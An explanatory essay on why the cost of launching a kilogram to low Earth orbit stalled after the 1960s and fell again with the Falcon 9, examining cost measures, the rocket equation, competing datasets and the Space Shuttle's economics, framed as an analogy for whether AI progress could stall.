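# Why space launch costs stalled for decades, how they fell again, and what this implies for AI progress

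## What launch cost measures, and how it moved from 1957 to 2025

A launch vehicle is a rocket that carries a payload (a satellite, a crew capsule, cargo for a space station) from the ground into orbit. Engineers and economists usually compare launch vehicles by the cost of putting one kilogram into low Earth orbit (LEO), the region up to about 2,000 km above the surface. That cost fell very fast in the decade after the first satellite, Sputnik, was launched in 1957, then changed little for decades. It fell again after 2010, when the American company SpaceX first flew its Falcon 9 rocket. This history is a useful comparison for anyone asking whether progress in artificial intelligence could stall, and whether new organisations could restart it if it did.

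Hardly anyone disputes that outline, but the size and dates of the two falls are less settled because people use "launch cost" for several different quantities. The same rocket can look cheap or very expensive depending on which one they pick.

### Cost, price and payload

List price is the price a provider advertises, including profit. Marginal cost is what the operator spends on one more flight when the factory, launch pad and staff are already in place. Unit flyaway cost is the cost of manufacturing one vehicle, including factory overheads but not research and development. Full cost adds to that the cost of launching the vehicle and each flight's share of development costs.

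*Halfway to anywhere* (Eilingsfeld, 2016), a talk to professional cost estimators, breaks down what a customer pays for a launch, using a scheme that the International Academy of Astronautics approved in 1998. The cost per flight is the sum of the costs of the vehicle, direct operations and indirect operations. The vehicle cost covers a new rocket for each flight if the rocket is expendable, or a share of the purchase price plus refurbishment if it is reused. Direct operations include ground crews, mission control and propellant, while indirect operations include administration and upkeep of the launch site. The price per flight adds a charge to recover development costs and a profit margin. The customer's total also includes insurance.

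These levels can differ greatly. According to *How much does it cost to launch a reused Falcon 9?*, SpaceX offered a flight on a reused Falcon 9 for $50 million, while Elon Musk, its founder and chief executive, put the marginal cost at $15 million. SpaceX could still have lost money on the rocket up to that point, because the marginal cost leaves out what the company had spent on designing it.

The development cost added to each flight depends almost entirely on how often the rocket flies. *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (Jones, 2018), a conference paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, reports an estimate of $443 million for developing the Falcon 9. That adds $44 million per flight if spread over ten flights, but only about $700,000 if spread over the roughly 620 flights the Falcon 9 had made by March 2026. A government rocket that flies twice a year makes too few flights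 to spread its development cost so thinly.

The choice of measure can even reverse a ranking. Jones recounts a dispute over whether the Space Shuttle, NASA's partly reusable crewed vehicle, or SpaceX's Falcon 9 and Dragon capsule delivered cargo to the International Space Station more cheaply. Ravi Margasahayam, a NASA engineer speaking as a private citizen, thought the Shuttle had been cheaper. He and the reporters who quoted him divided $500 million per Shuttle flight by 50,000 pounds of cargo to get $10,000 a pound. For SpaceX, they divided $133 million per flight by the 5,000 pounds that a recent mission had carried, to get about $27,000 a pound. Jones used $1.5 billion per Shuttle flight. He put the Shuttle's cargo at only 16,050 kg, because the station's orbit is harder to reach than the lowest ones, and used Dragon's full capacity of 6,000 kg. On his figures SpaceX was cheaper, at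 $22,200 per kilogram compared with $93,400 for the Shuttle.

One calculation makes the Shuttle cheaper by a factor of nearly three, and the other makes it more expensive by a factor of four. The largest part of that difference comes from tripling the cost of a Shuttle flight, and almost as much comes from using Dragon's theoretical capacity instead of the cargo it delivered. Jones is clearly right about the Shuttle's payload to the station. On the rest, the two sides measured different things. Even on Jones's numbers, the newer system has a fourfold cost advantage for trips to the station, compared with more than twentyfold to an ordinary low orbit, because Dragon adds cost and takes up payload.

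Payload figures can mislead as much as cost figures. The usual convention divides the cost of a flight by the heaviest load the rocket could carry, but Eilingsfeld warns that rockets rarely fly full. SpaceX's totals support him. The company reported in the prospectus for its stock-market flotation that it had put about 7,400 tonnes into orbit over about 650 launches by March 2026. That is 11.4 tonnes a launch, half of the Falcon 9's advertised capacity of about 23 tonnes. Some of those payloads went to higher orbits, where the capacity is much smaller, so the rockets were fuller than the ratio suggests. Small customers also face different prices. According to New Space Economy, a customer on SpaceX's shared flights pays $350,000 for up to 50 kg and $7,000 for each further kilogram. The owner of a 10 kg satellite therefore pays $35,000 per kilogram to fly on one of the cheapest rockets ever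 built.

### Why reaching orbit costs so much

Staying in orbit is a matter of speed. At an altitude of 185 km a satellite has to move sideways at about 7.8 km/s, or it falls back. The rocket also loses speed to gravity and air resistance on the way up, so engineers typically budget for a total of around 9.4 km/s. A rocket gains that speed by throwing exhaust backwards, and here the trouble starts, because the propellant it will burn in the fifth minute is dead weight that it has to accelerate during the first four. The rocket equation, which Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903, gives the result:

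$$\Delta v = v_e \ln\left(\frac{m_0}{m_f}\right)$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the gain in speed, $v_e$ is the exhaust speed, $m_0$ is the mass when the engines light and $m_f$ is the mass when the propellant runs out. An engine that burns kerosene with liquid oxygen has an exhaust speed of roughly 3.3 km/s. Dividing 9.4 by 3.3 gives 2.85, and $e^{2.85}$ is about 17, so the rocket must weigh about 17 times as much at liftoff as it does when the propellant runs out. Propellant makes up 94 percent of the liftoff mass, leaving slightly less than 6 percent for the tanks, engines, electronics and payload.

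The relation is exponential, so a small shortfall in speed has a large effect. If the mission needed a tenth more speed, the remainder would shrink by about a quarter, from 5.8 to 4.4 percent.

Staging gets around this problem. Suppose each stage's tanks and engines weigh 6 percent of the rocket's total mass when that stage ignites. A single-stage rocket then cannot reach orbit even without a payload, because only 5.8 percent of its liftoff mass would remain at burnout and its structure alone weighs 6 percent. With two stages, each burn provides 4.7 km/s, which requires a mass ratio of only 4.2 and leaves 24 percent of the starting mass. The rocket drops the empty first stage, which is 6 percent, and continues with 18 percent of its liftoff mass. The upper stage repeats the process and delivers 18 percent of that 18 percent, or 3.3 percent of the liftoff mass, as payload. The first Falcon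 9 did somewhat worse. An early SpaceX brochure gave its liftoff mass as 480 tonnes and its payload to LEO as 10,450 kg, which is 2.2 percent.

This arithmetic raises costs in two ways. First, such thin margins push designers to make the structure as light as they can, which requires analysis, testing and special materials. Jones's list of technical causes of high cost, which draws on a 1996 handbook by Wertz and Larson, begins with the pursuit of maximum performance and minimum weight, a habit that launch vehicles inherited from ballistic missiles. Second, staging means throwing hardware away. An expendable rocket loses all of its engines and tanks on every flight, and nearly every rocket was expendable before the Falcon 9 began landing.

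Fuel, by contrast, adds little to the cost of a launch. Eilingsfeld calculates that a kilogram in a 185 km orbit has about 32 megajoules, or 9 kilowatt-hours, more energy than the same kilogram on the ground at the equator. That much energy costs a dollar or two at household electricity prices. A rocket wastes most of the energy in its propellant, but propellant is also cheap. An estimate in The Space Review puts consumables at about 0.3 percent of the launch price, which for a $62 million Falcon 9 would be about $190,000, or $8 per kilogram of a full load.

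Raw materials are also a small part of the cost, which Eilingsfeld puts at 5 to 10 percent of the recurring cost of space systems. Most of the rest goes to the people who build, test and launch the vehicle, and to the factories and launch sites where they work. With an expendable rocket, the customer pays for a whole vehicle and uses it once. An operator can therefore cut the cost per kilogram by building the hardware with fewer hours of work, spreading fixed costs over more flights, carrying more on each flight, or recovering the hardware for reuse.

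### The record by vehicle

Jones collected cost figures for 36 launch systems, converted them to 2018 dollars and plotted each one against the date of its first launch. A selection gives the shape:

| Launch vehicle | Country | First launch, as Jones dates it | 2018 dollars per kg to LEO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanguard | United States | 1957 | 894,700 |
| Scout | United States | 1961 | 111,800 |
| Titan II | United States | 1962 | 31,000 |
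| Proton | Soviet Union | 1965 | 4,100 |
| Saturn V | United States | 1968 | 5,200 |
| Titan-Centaur | United States | 1974 | 11,200 |
| Space Shuttle | United States | 1981 | 61,700 |
| Zenit 2 | Soviet Union | 1985 | 4,400 |
| Titan IV | United States | 1989 | 24,700 |
| Pegasus XL | United States | 1990 | 43,500 |
| Atlas IIA | United States | 1991 | 19,800 |
| Ariane 5G | Europe | 1996 | 13,100 |
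| Falcon 9 | United States | 2010 | 2,700 |
| Falcon Heavy | United States | 2018 | 1,400 |

Launch cost per kilogram fell by a factor of about 170 in roughly a decade, from Vanguard to the Saturn V, the Apollo Moon rocket. The 22 systems that first flew between 1970 and 2000 average $18,500 per kilogram, and most cost between $10,000 and $32,000. The later Falcon 9 costs $2,700 per kilogram, about a seventh of that average.

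Many later claims about SpaceX use the average of $18,500 as their baseline. Jones gave every vehicle equal weight, however often it flew, and the Shuttle alone raises the average from about $16,600 to $18,500. The median of all 22 systems is about $16,000. Using either lower figure as the baseline makes the later fall in cost look slightly smaller.

Jones also compared different kinds of cost. His Shuttle figure spreads the lifetime cost of the whole programme over its flights, while his Falcon 9 figure is an advertised price. The Christian Science Monitor's *SpaceX delays Falcon Heavy rocket debut launch* cites a NASA average of $450 million per Shuttle flight. At the Shuttle's full capacity of 27,500 kg, that is about $16,400 per kilogram, which would make the Shuttle cheaper than the Titan IV and the Atlas IIA instead of more expensive than every other system since 1970.

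Jones's figure for the Saturn V, $5,200 per kilogram, comes from a magazine article and looks low. The Monitor, citing the Congressional Budget Office, gives about $6,500 per pound in 2016 dollars, or $14,300 per kilogram. Eilingsfeld's price per unit of energy delivered works out to about $11,000 per kilogram in 2010 dollars. If the higher estimates are closer to the truth, American launch costs fell to somewhere above $10,000 per kilogram by the end of the 1960s and stayed there, rather than rising again from a much lower level in 1968.

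The cheap rockets of the long middle period came from the Soviet Union and China. Jones writes that seven of the 22 systems cost less than $10,000 per kilogram, that all seven were Soviet or Chinese, and that subsidies may explain their low cost. His table, however, shows only five, with China's Long March 2C at exactly $10,000. The cheapest Western system of those decades was the Titan-Centaur at $11,200.

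How much the Falcon 9 improved on earlier rockets depends on whether subsidies explain the low Soviet figures. No system in Jones's table that first flew between 1966 and 2009 was cheaper per kilogram than the Soviet Proton of 1965. If the Soviet figures reflect real costs, engineers knew how to launch for $4,000 to $5,000 per kilogram by the mid-1960s, the puzzle is why nobody else matched them, and the Falcon 9's advantage over the Zenit 2 is under 40 percent. If the figures reflect state support, or exchange rates that made Soviet labour look cheap, the Falcon 9 was a much bigger step. Jones does not settle the question, and his data are too rough to do so. He seems to list one Soviet rocket twice, as "Cosmos" at $12,400 and "Kosmos" at $8,000, from two different sources.

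### The record by year, and the length of the plateau

In *From Sputnik to Starship*, Terzi and Nicoli (2026) used data on 4,405 launches from 1960 to 2025, covering more than 330 rocket configurations, to calculate the average cost per kilogram to orbit for the rockets that flew each year. They used unit flyaway cost, which excludes development. They counted payload as the maximum a rocket could lift, converted payloads for higher orbits to their LEO equivalent, and expressed all costs in 2024 dollars.

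Their average started at $87,023 per kilogram in 1960 and dropped to roughly $20,000 in the early 1970s. It rose slightly after the Saturn V retired, stayed broadly stable until the early 1990s, and then fell to $3,868 in 2025.

The two studies agree more closely on the level of the plateau than they seem to. US consumer prices rose by about a quarter between 2018 and 2024, so Terzi and Nicoli's $20,000, in 2024 dollars, is about $16,000 in the 2018 dollars Jones uses, the same as the median of his 22 systems. The studies disagree about how long the plateau lasted. Jones's chart shows little change for forty years, from 1970 to 2010, while Terzi and Nicoli's series shows a stall of about twenty years, with costs already falling well before SpaceX existed.

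The difference comes from what each study counts. Jones counts each rocket once, in the year of its debut, so a Proton that flew in 1995 does not affect his figures for the 1990s, because the design dates from 1965. Terzi and Nicoli count that flight in 1995, so their average can fall when customers move to rockets that were already cheaper. For example, if two rockets cost $20,000 and $5,000 per kilogram, and the cheaper one's share of the payload rises from a fifth to three fifths, the average falls from $17,000 to $11,000, although neither rocket's cost has changed. Economists call this shift reallocation, and Terzi and Nicoli find that it contributed more to the decline of the last three decades than cost reductions within rocket families did.

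Both accounts can be right. For about forty years hardly anyone introduced a rocket that was cheaper than the best of the old ones, but the average cost of launching a kilogram was lower in the second half of that period. The shorter stall, in average cost, matters more to a satellite owner, while the longer one is more useful for studying technical progress. The longer stall is also more relevant to AI, where the question is whether the frontier of what engineers can build has stopped moving.

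Other widely used data follow Jones's design and have the same limitation. *Space Launch to Low Earth Orbit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, assigns each vehicle a single cost per kilogram on a dedicated launch. Our World in Data's *Cost of space launches to low Earth orbit* (2025) charts those figures for 1962 to 2019 in 2021 dollars and sorts the vehicles into small, medium and heavy. The sorting helps because small rockets are nearly always expensive per kilogram. The tiny Pegasus XL, for example, was cheap to develop but was the second most expensive system of its era in Jones's table. Eilingsfeld used a similar vehicle chart from 2010 when he said in 2016 that costs had stagnated since Apollo and that the revolution was yet to come. He attributed the steep fall from 1958 to 1968 to larger payloads and to upper stages that burn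 very cold liquefied propellants, and the later variation to vehicle size and annual flight rate.

### What is wrong with $2,700 per kilogram

The most widely repeated figure in this field is the Falcon 9's $2,700 per kilogram. SpaceX's 2026 prospectus says that, "according to NASA", the first version of the rocket cut launch cost to about that level in 2010, some 85 percent below the historical average of $18,500. An earlier draft, SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), lists Jones's conference paper among the filing's sources. Jones got the figure by dividing SpaceX's advertised price of $62 million by its advertised payload of 22,800 kg, so the attribution to NASA adds no independent support.

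The division itself is flawed because a rocket can carry less payload if its booster is to land. The booster must carry landing legs and keep some propellant in reserve. When SpaceX published the $62 million price in May 2016, SpaceNews reported that the rocket could carry 8,300 kg to geostationary transfer orbit if the booster was thrown away and 5,500 kg if it came back. Most communications satellites begin in this high elliptical orbit. Musk said at the time that the maximum payload figures applied to expendable rockets and that customers should subtract 30 to 40 percent for a reusable booster. SpaceX also told SpaceNews that the listed prices were no guide to launches into low Earth orbit, but Jones used them for that purpose.

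In Jones's defence, SpaceX had not yet set separate prices in 2016, so the same $62 million nominally applied whether or not the booster returned. SpaceX's *Capabilities & Services* (2024) distinguishes the two cases. It lists a price of $69.75 million for up to 5.5 tonnes to transfer orbit, the limit for a recoverable booster, and notes beside it that the 22,000 kg to LEO is for a fully expendable vehicle. Dividing that price by 22,000 kg therefore combines the price of a recoverable launch with the payload of a more expensive expendable one.

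The date is also wrong, because the Falcon 9 of 2010 could not lift 22,800 kg. SpaceX's early brochure lists 10,450 kg to LEO and prices of $54 million to $59.5 million for missions in 2013, or $5,200 to $5,700 per kilogram. Eilingsfeld's energy price for the Falcon 9 implies nearly the same value, about $5,400. That is around $6,000 in 2018 dollars, well above Jones's figures of $4,100 for the Proton and $4,400 for the Zenit 2.

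A fairer figure for today uses the current price and a load that a Falcon 9 has carried while recovering its booster. SpaceX's list price for 2026 is $74 million, again for up to 5.5 tonnes to transfer orbit, according to AllMind's *SpaceX’s Tuesday twilight Falcon 9 rocket launch sends 29 Starlink satellites*. The heaviest loads to LEO are batches of satellites for Starlink, SpaceX's internet network. Teslarati's *SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket launches heaviest payload yet* puts the heaviest early batches at about 15.6 tonnes and a later one at 16.7. A subsequent mission carried 17.6 tonnes, which Teslarati described as a likely record at the time, and still landed its booster on a ship. That load is 23 percent below the expendable maximum that Jones used, a smaller penalty than under Musk's rule of thumb.

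| Basis for the Falcon 9 | Price | Payload to LEO | Price per kg, in dollars of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, 2013 missions | $54–59.5 million | 10,450 kg | $5,200–5,700 |
| Jones's calculation | $62 million | 22,800 kg, booster discarded | $2,720 |
| Jones's price with Musk's deduction | $62 million | 13,700–16,000 kg, booster recovered | $3,900–4,500 |
| 2026 price, heavy Starlink load | $74 million | 17,600 kg, booster recovered | $4,200 |

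Prices have risen by roughly 30 percent since 2018, so $4,200 today is about $3,200 in Jones's dollars, only a fifth above his figure of $2,700. His figure is an optimistic but not absurd estimate of what a customer with a perfectly packed payload now pays.

However, nobody pays that price for a Starlink launch. The blog Live in the Future quotes the prospectus as saying that SpaceX books no internal revenue when it launches its own satellites, and instead adds the launch costs to the value of the satellites. By the blog's count, these flights made up 122 of SpaceX's about 170 launches in 2025. Most SpaceX launches therefore have no price, and the company does not publish what they cost.

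The error about 2010 matters more than the one about today because it changes the timing of the fall. The first Falcon 9 was priced at about $6,000 per kilogram in 2018 dollars, which was two thirds below the old average, not 85 percent below as stated in the prospectus. SpaceX offered that price for missions in 2013, but no Falcon 9 booster landed until December 2015. The further drop on paper to $2,700 came from the rocket's advertised payload, which more than doubled with the booster thrown away, while the price per launch rose slightly between the brochure and 2016.

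## The early rockets and the Space Shuttle, 1957 to 2011

### From missiles to the Saturn V

Most early launchers began as weapons. A modified R-7, the Soviet Union's first intercontinental missile, put Sputnik into orbit, and the United States converted its Thor, Atlas and Titan missiles into satellite launchers. The armed forces had already paid to develop the engines, tanks and guidance that the space programmes of the early 1960s started with. Vanguard was an exception, a tiny rocket that the US Navy based on research rockets. At $894,700 per kilogram, it was the most expensive rocket in Jones's table.

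Size explains most of the fall from that figure. Vanguard could lift roughly 10 kg, so a launch must have cost about $9 million in 2018 dollars. Jones puts a Saturn V launch at $728 million and its payload at 140 tonnes. The cost of a launch therefore rose about 80-fold from Vanguard to the Saturn V, while the payload rose about 14,000-fold. Even if a Saturn V launch really cost $2 billion, as the higher estimates imply, payload grew far faster than cost. Many expenses, such as guidance, tracking stations and a ground crew, barely depend on the size of the rocket.

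The bigger rockets also burned better propellant. Liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen give an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s, a third more than kerosene. In the earlier example of a two-stage rocket, switching the upper stage from kerosene to hydrogen would raise the payload from 18 to 28 percent of the stage's mass, if the tanks and engines weighed the same. The real gain is smaller because liquid hydrogen is bulky and needs heavier tanks. The Saturn V burned hydrogen in its two upper stages, and its payload was nearly 5 percent of its liftoff mass.

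This way of cutting costs depends on having heavier cargo to send. The Saturn V was built to take astronauts to the Moon, and no satellite owner needed 140 tonnes in orbit. It last flew in 1973, and Shubov (2021) notes in *Feasibility Study For Multiply Reusable Space Launch System* that two of the rockets were left over.

The rockets that remained in service were still designed like missiles. A missile flies once, and its designers want it to carry the heaviest warhead as far as possible, so they cut weight wherever they can and accept the cost. A launcher built to be cheap would have thicker structures, fewer parts and engines that run well below their limits, even if it had to be larger to lift the same load. Jones, drawing on Wertz and Larson's handbook, mentions a study that suggested such methods could have cut the cost of the Saturn V to a fifth, though nobody tested that estimate.

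High launch costs were also self-reinforcing. When every kilogram is expensive to launch, satellite builders pack as much capability as possible into each kilogram, which makes the satellites expensive too. Their owners then care more about the rocket's reliability than its price, and pay for more analysis and inspection. By 1970 satellites cost far more than their launches, which later mattered a great deal to the case for the Space Shuttle.

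### What planners expected around 1970

Hopes for cheaper launches centred on reusable vehicles. *The Space Shuttle Decision*, a history by T. A. Heppenheimer from the National Space Society, gives two of the bolder forecasts. In May 1969 an engineer named Clauser predicted that within a decade an average citizen would be able to afford a trip to the Moon. A year later Max Hunter of Lockheed proposed that a fully reusable vehicle flying 95 times a year would cost $350,000 a flight, or $7 per pound of payload. More sober forecasts were also far too low. According to Shubov, planners in the early 1970s expected launches in the 1980s to cost $400 to $600 per kilogram in 2015 dollars.

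NASA commissioned an economic study of the Shuttle from Mathematica, a consultancy in Princeton. *Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System* (Heiss and Morgenstern, 1972) compared the Shuttle with expendable rockets on the same list of missions. Its main case had 514 Shuttle flights from 1979 to 1990, about 43 a year. A second case added back some military missions, for a total of 624 flights.

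Heiss and Morgenstern asked how large a development cost the Shuttle's savings could repay if the government required a return of 10 percent a year after inflation. The answer was $10.2 billion in 1970 dollars with 514 flights, and $13.9 billion with 624. They estimated the actual cost at $7.5 billion, including five orbiters, a second launch site and a "space tug" to move satellites between the Shuttle's low orbit and higher ones. The Shuttle would therefore break even at 25 to 30 flights a year. They called the economic case very strong.

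Their cost tables show where the savings were supposed to come from. The figures below are the totals of their yearly estimates for the 514-flight programme, in billions of undiscounted 1970 dollars.

| | Existing expendable rockets | New expendable rockets | Shuttle and tug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing, buying and launching the vehicles | 12.2 | 10.8 | 12.2 |
| Developing, building and refurbishing the satellites | 29.8 | 29.0 | 22.5 |
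| Total | 42.0 | 39.7 | 34.7 |

In Heiss and Morgenstern's estimates, the Shuttle would save nothing on launches through 1990, because development costs would cancel out the savings from its cheaper flights, at about $9 million each. The entire $7.3 billion saving would come from satellites, which the tug and the Shuttle would bring back for repair at an expected 39 percent of the price of a new one. Heiss and Morgenstern said openly that this saving was the main economic benefit. But NASA never built the tug, and Shuttle crews brought only a handful of satellites back to Earth for reuse.

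In March 1972 NASA announced that the Shuttle would put payloads into orbit for $160 a pound, compared with $900 to $5,600 for existing rockets. Senator Walter Mondale asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, to check the numbers. GAO's *Analysis Of Cost Estimates For The Space Shuttle And Two Alternate Programs* (1973) estimated the cost at $3,500 a pound, based on NASA's own plan of 581 flights.

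NASA had divided the cost of one flight by the Shuttle's maximum load of 65,000 pounds, but its plan had an average load of about 12 percent of that. Correcting for the load raises the cost from $160 a pound to about $1,300. NASA had also left out the $8.1 billion for developing and buying the Shuttle, which adds nearly $1,800 a pound. On the same basis, GAO put the existing rockets at $3,100 a pound and an improved family of expendable rockets at $2,600. On NASA's own assumptions, the Shuttle would cost the most per pound of the three through 1990.

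GAO agreed with NASA that cost per pound was a poor test of whether the whole programme was worthwhile, since it leaves out the satellites. But the case for the Shuttle also looked weak on total cost. With future spending discounted at 10 percent a year, the Shuttle programme would cost $14.4 billion through 1990, compared with $14.2 billion for existing rockets and $13.4 billion for new expendable rockets. The Shuttle would be the cheapest of the three only if it kept flying at the same pace for decades more.

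During GAO's review, NASA submitted a new plan with 779 flights, and the claimed saving rose from $5.2 billion to $16 billion. Nearly all of the extra saving again came from cheaper payloads. NASA also told the auditors that "the Shuttle justification in the first instance is not economics". NASA wanted a way to keep sending people into space, and it believed the Shuttle would make new kinds of work possible there. GAO accepted that Congress might approve the Shuttle for such reasons, but advised against approving it for the savings.

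### What NASA built

Heiss and Morgenstern first studied a fully reusable design, in which a winged booster with its own crew would carry a winged orbiter partway up and then fly home. They estimated that it would cost $12.8 billion to develop, including a space tug, and $4.6 million per flight. NASA could not afford to build it. In May 1971 the White House budget office proposed capping NASA's budget at $3.2 billion a year, and NASA responded with a plan that limited Shuttle spending to $1 billion a year. According to the National Space Society, that was enough to build an orbiter but not a booster.

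NASA therefore built a partly reusable vehicle. The orbiter, which carried the crew, the cargo and three main engines, glided back to a runway. Two solid-fuel boosters parachuted into the sea, and ships collected them for technicians to take apart, clean and refill. A large external tank fed hydrogen and oxygen to the main engines, then broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, so every flight needed a new one. GAO had warned that the tank might cost twice as much as NASA expected.

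The reusable parts needed a great deal of work between flights. An orbiter returned at nearly 8 km/s and lost almost all of that speed through friction with the air. More than 20,000 silica tiles protected its aluminium skin from the heat. The tiles were brittle and most had their own shape, so technicians had to inspect and replace them one by one. The main engines were light for their thrust and ran at very high pressure, which wore out their pumps. Crews removed the engines after each flight for inspection and repair. NASA had hoped to fly each orbiter again after about two weeks, but the shortest interval between two launches of the same orbiter was 54 days, in 1985.

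NASA had told GAO that launching the Shuttle would take fewer people than launching the Titan IIIC, a smaller rocket with no crew. GAO's auditors thought this was optimistic. Jones quotes a 1993 conference paper in which Rutledge counted 10,000 contractors and 1,000 civil servants in launch operations alone. Physics Today's *Cheap access to space still a distant dream* (2011) reports that 35,000 people serviced and maintained the vehicles.

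The Shuttle never came close to its planned flight rate. Michigan Public's *Shuttle legacy grand though not what was planned* (2011) quotes Roger Pielke, a political scientist who studied the programme's costs for two decades, as saying that the promise in the early 1970s was 48 flights a year at a marginal cost of about $15 million each. According to *More, Better, Cheaper*, a chapter from a NASA book, NASA promised customers a ride for one-third to two-thirds of the price of an expendable rocket. That price left out the original development cost and assumed more than 50 flights a year. The Shuttle first flew in 1981, two years later than planned, and its best year was 1985, with nine flights.

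On 28 January 1986 a joint in one of Challenger's boosters leaked hot gas, and the vehicle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. They were going to deploy a communications relay satellite, which an expendable rocket could have done without risking anyone's life. The Shuttle did not fly again for 32 months. In August 1986 President Reagan took it out of the commercial satellite launch business, and NASA then kept it mostly for work that needed astronauts, such as repairing the Hubble telescope and building the space station. The programme thus lost many of the customers who were supposed to share its fixed costs.

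In 1973 NASA assumed it would lose no more than one orbiter in the first 1,000 flights. GAO thought this too optimistic and looked for comparisons. The most pessimistic, based on the early record of the F-111 combat aircraft, implied about 12 losses in 581 flights. By its retirement in 2011 the Shuttle had flown 135 times and NASA had lost two orbiters, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. At that rate NASA would have lost eight or nine orbiters in 581 flights.

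### Cost per flight

The flight rate matters so much because most of the money went on keeping the Shuttle ready to fly. If $F$ is the fixed cost of a year, $n$ the number of flights and $m$ the marginal cost of one more, the cost per flight is

$$c = \frac{F}{n} + m$$

GAO's *Space Transportation* reports NASA's estimate that cancelling one Shuttle flight in fiscal year 1993 would have saved $44.4 million, or about $63 million in 2010 dollars. This saving is the marginal cost of a flight, $m$. NASA attributed some 90 percent of a flight's operating cost to the fixed expense of being able to fly eight or nine times a year. *Space Shuttle Costs* (Pielke, 2011) also shows that the program's yearly cost depended little on the number of flights. In 2010 dollars, the Shuttle cost $4.1 billion in 1997, when it flew eight times, and $3.9 billion in 1999, when it flew three times. In 2004, after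 the loss of Columbia, it cost $5.0 billion and did not fly.

*NASA's Commercial Cargo Providers* (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, 2011), a paper congressional staff prepared for a hearing on cargo deliveries to the space station, assumes that the Shuttle costs $3.0 billion a year and flies four times a year with 16 tonnes of cargo each time. That comes to $750 million a flight and $21,268 a pound, or about $46,900 per kilogram. At a marginal cost of $63 million each, the four flights account for only about $250 million of the $3.0 billion, and the remaining $2.75 billion or so is fixed. The table shows how other flight rates would have changed the cost if $F$ and $m$ had stayed the same.

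| Flights a year | Share of fixed cost per flight | Marginal cost | Cost per flight, 2010 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, as in the House paper | $687 million | $63 million | $750 million |
| 9, the record | $305 million | $63 million | $368 million |
| 30, the break-even rate of 1972 | $92 million | $63 million | $155 million |
| 48, the promise | $57 million | $63 million | $120 million |

Pielke and his colleague Rad Byerly estimated that the Shuttle cost about $1.5 billion a flight, twice the figure in the House paper. They divided everything the government spent on the Shuttle from 1971 to 2010, $192 billion in 2010 dollars, by 131 flights. Jones uses their estimate and says that $750 million is too low by half.

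Part of the gap is development spending, which the House paper leaves out. NASA spent $38 billion on the Shuttle up to the end of 1981, or about $290 million for each of the 131 flights, which accounts for two fifths of the difference. The rest comes from annual spending. From 1982 to 2010 the Shuttle cost an average of $5.3 billion a year and flew about 4.5 times a year, or $1.2 billion a flight excluding development. That average includes the replacement for Challenger and the years after both accidents, when spending continued with few flights or none. The House paper's $3.0 billion is lower than Pielke's total for any year from 1982 to 2010, after adjusting for inflation, so it is too low even as an estimate of the programme's running costs.

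Each figure is useful for a different decision. The $63 million was relevant to whether to add a flight in 1993. To decide whether to continue the programme for another year, Congress needed the annual cost divided by the expected number of flights. The $1.5 billion is relevant to whether the country should build the Shuttle at all, the question GAO examined in 1973.

### Why the Shuttle did not make launch cheap

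Jones concludes that reuse probably contributed to the Shuttle's high cost because of the work needed between flights. The formula gives some support to another explanation, that the Shuttle flew too rarely. At 48 flights a year, each costing $120 million and carrying a full load of 27.5 tonnes, the Shuttle would have cost about $4,400 per kilogram in 2010 dollars, less than half the cost per kilogram of the cheapest Western rocket of the period.

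That calculation has two problems. First, the loads would not have been full, since NASA planned for them to average 12 percent of capacity. Second, the Shuttle could not have flown 48 times a year with the same fleet and staff. Four orbiters that each flew every 54 days, the best interval NASA ever achieved, would have made 27 flights a year. More flights would have required more orbiters and technicians, and so a larger $F$. The flight rate was therefore low partly because the Shuttle was hard to reuse.

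No number of flights would have brought the Shuttle's cost per flight down to what NASA promised. Heiss and Morgenstern estimated about $9 million a flight, or roughly $40 million in 2010 dollars, but the marginal cost alone was $63 million.

The fixed costs were not really fixed, either. The Shuttle flew eight times in both 1992 and 1997, but its annual cost fell by 40 percent, from $6.9 billion to $4.1 billion, so something other than the flight rate had kept the earlier figure high. In 1992, Pielke and Byerly forecast eight flights a year for the next two decades at $800 million each. The Shuttle averaged 4.7 flights a year. Annual spending was also well below their forecast, but the cost per flight was $1.0 billion.

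Some critics blame the Shuttle's high costs on its crew. The Shuttle could not fly without astronauts, so even a routine satellite delivery needed life support, trained pilots and a standard of safety that no cargo would justify. In Rutledge's breakdown, launch operations, mission operations and crew operations staff together made up a third of operating costs, and crew operations were only part of that third. Another quarter went on supporting NASA's centres, maintaining capability and improving the product. The direct cost of the crew was fairly small, but the indirect cost could have been much larger, since concern for the crew affected every inspection and kept the fleet on the ground for years after each accident. No source here separates the direct cost from the indirect cost.

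The last explanation is that politics spoiled the design. After the 2003 accident, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board described the Shuttle as the product of a series of political compromises. Besides the budget limit, NASA faced Air Force demands for a cargo bay 60 feet long, the ability to lift 40,000 pounds into polar orbit, and enough gliding range to land back at the launch site after one orbit. The gliding range required large delta wings, which added surface to cover with tiles. NASA accepted these demands because it needed military payloads to reach its planned number of flights. *Was the Space Shuttle a Mistake?* (Althouse, 2011) quotes the space historian John Logsdon, who called it poor public policy to make choices with such long-lasting consequences for short-term reasons.

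NASA did compromise on the design, but it is far from clear that the original would have been cheap. On Heiss and Morgenstern's figures, the fully reusable version cost $5.3 billion more to develop and saved less than $5 million a flight. That is about $2.4 billion over 514 flights, so their analysis favoured the design that was cheaper to develop even without a budget limit. The estimate of $4.6 million a flight also came from the industry studies that were so wrong about the Shuttle NASA built. A second winged vehicle with its own crew would have needed its own inspections and repairs, and nobody knew from experience how much work those would take.

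Refurbishment explains more of the Shuttle's high cost than any other single cause. It made each flight more expensive and limited how many flights could share the fixed costs. This is evidence against reusing a winged vehicle that returns from orbit through intense heat and needs weeks of work by thousands of people, but it is much weaker evidence against reusing a booster that separates at a fraction of orbital speed. Giving up reuse and crews would not have been enough to make launch cheap either. The Titan IV, the expendable rocket that carried heavy American military satellites from 1989, had neither a crew nor a reusable orbiter. It flew about twice a year, and Jones puts its cost at $24,700 per kilogram.

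## Protected suppliers and failed replacements, 1984 to 2010

The way the US government bought the Titan IV might explain why it was so expensive, which the Shuttle's design cannot. The government bought the rocket from a single company and cared far more about the satellite on top than about the price of launching it. Much of the world's launch industry worked in a similar way until about 2010.

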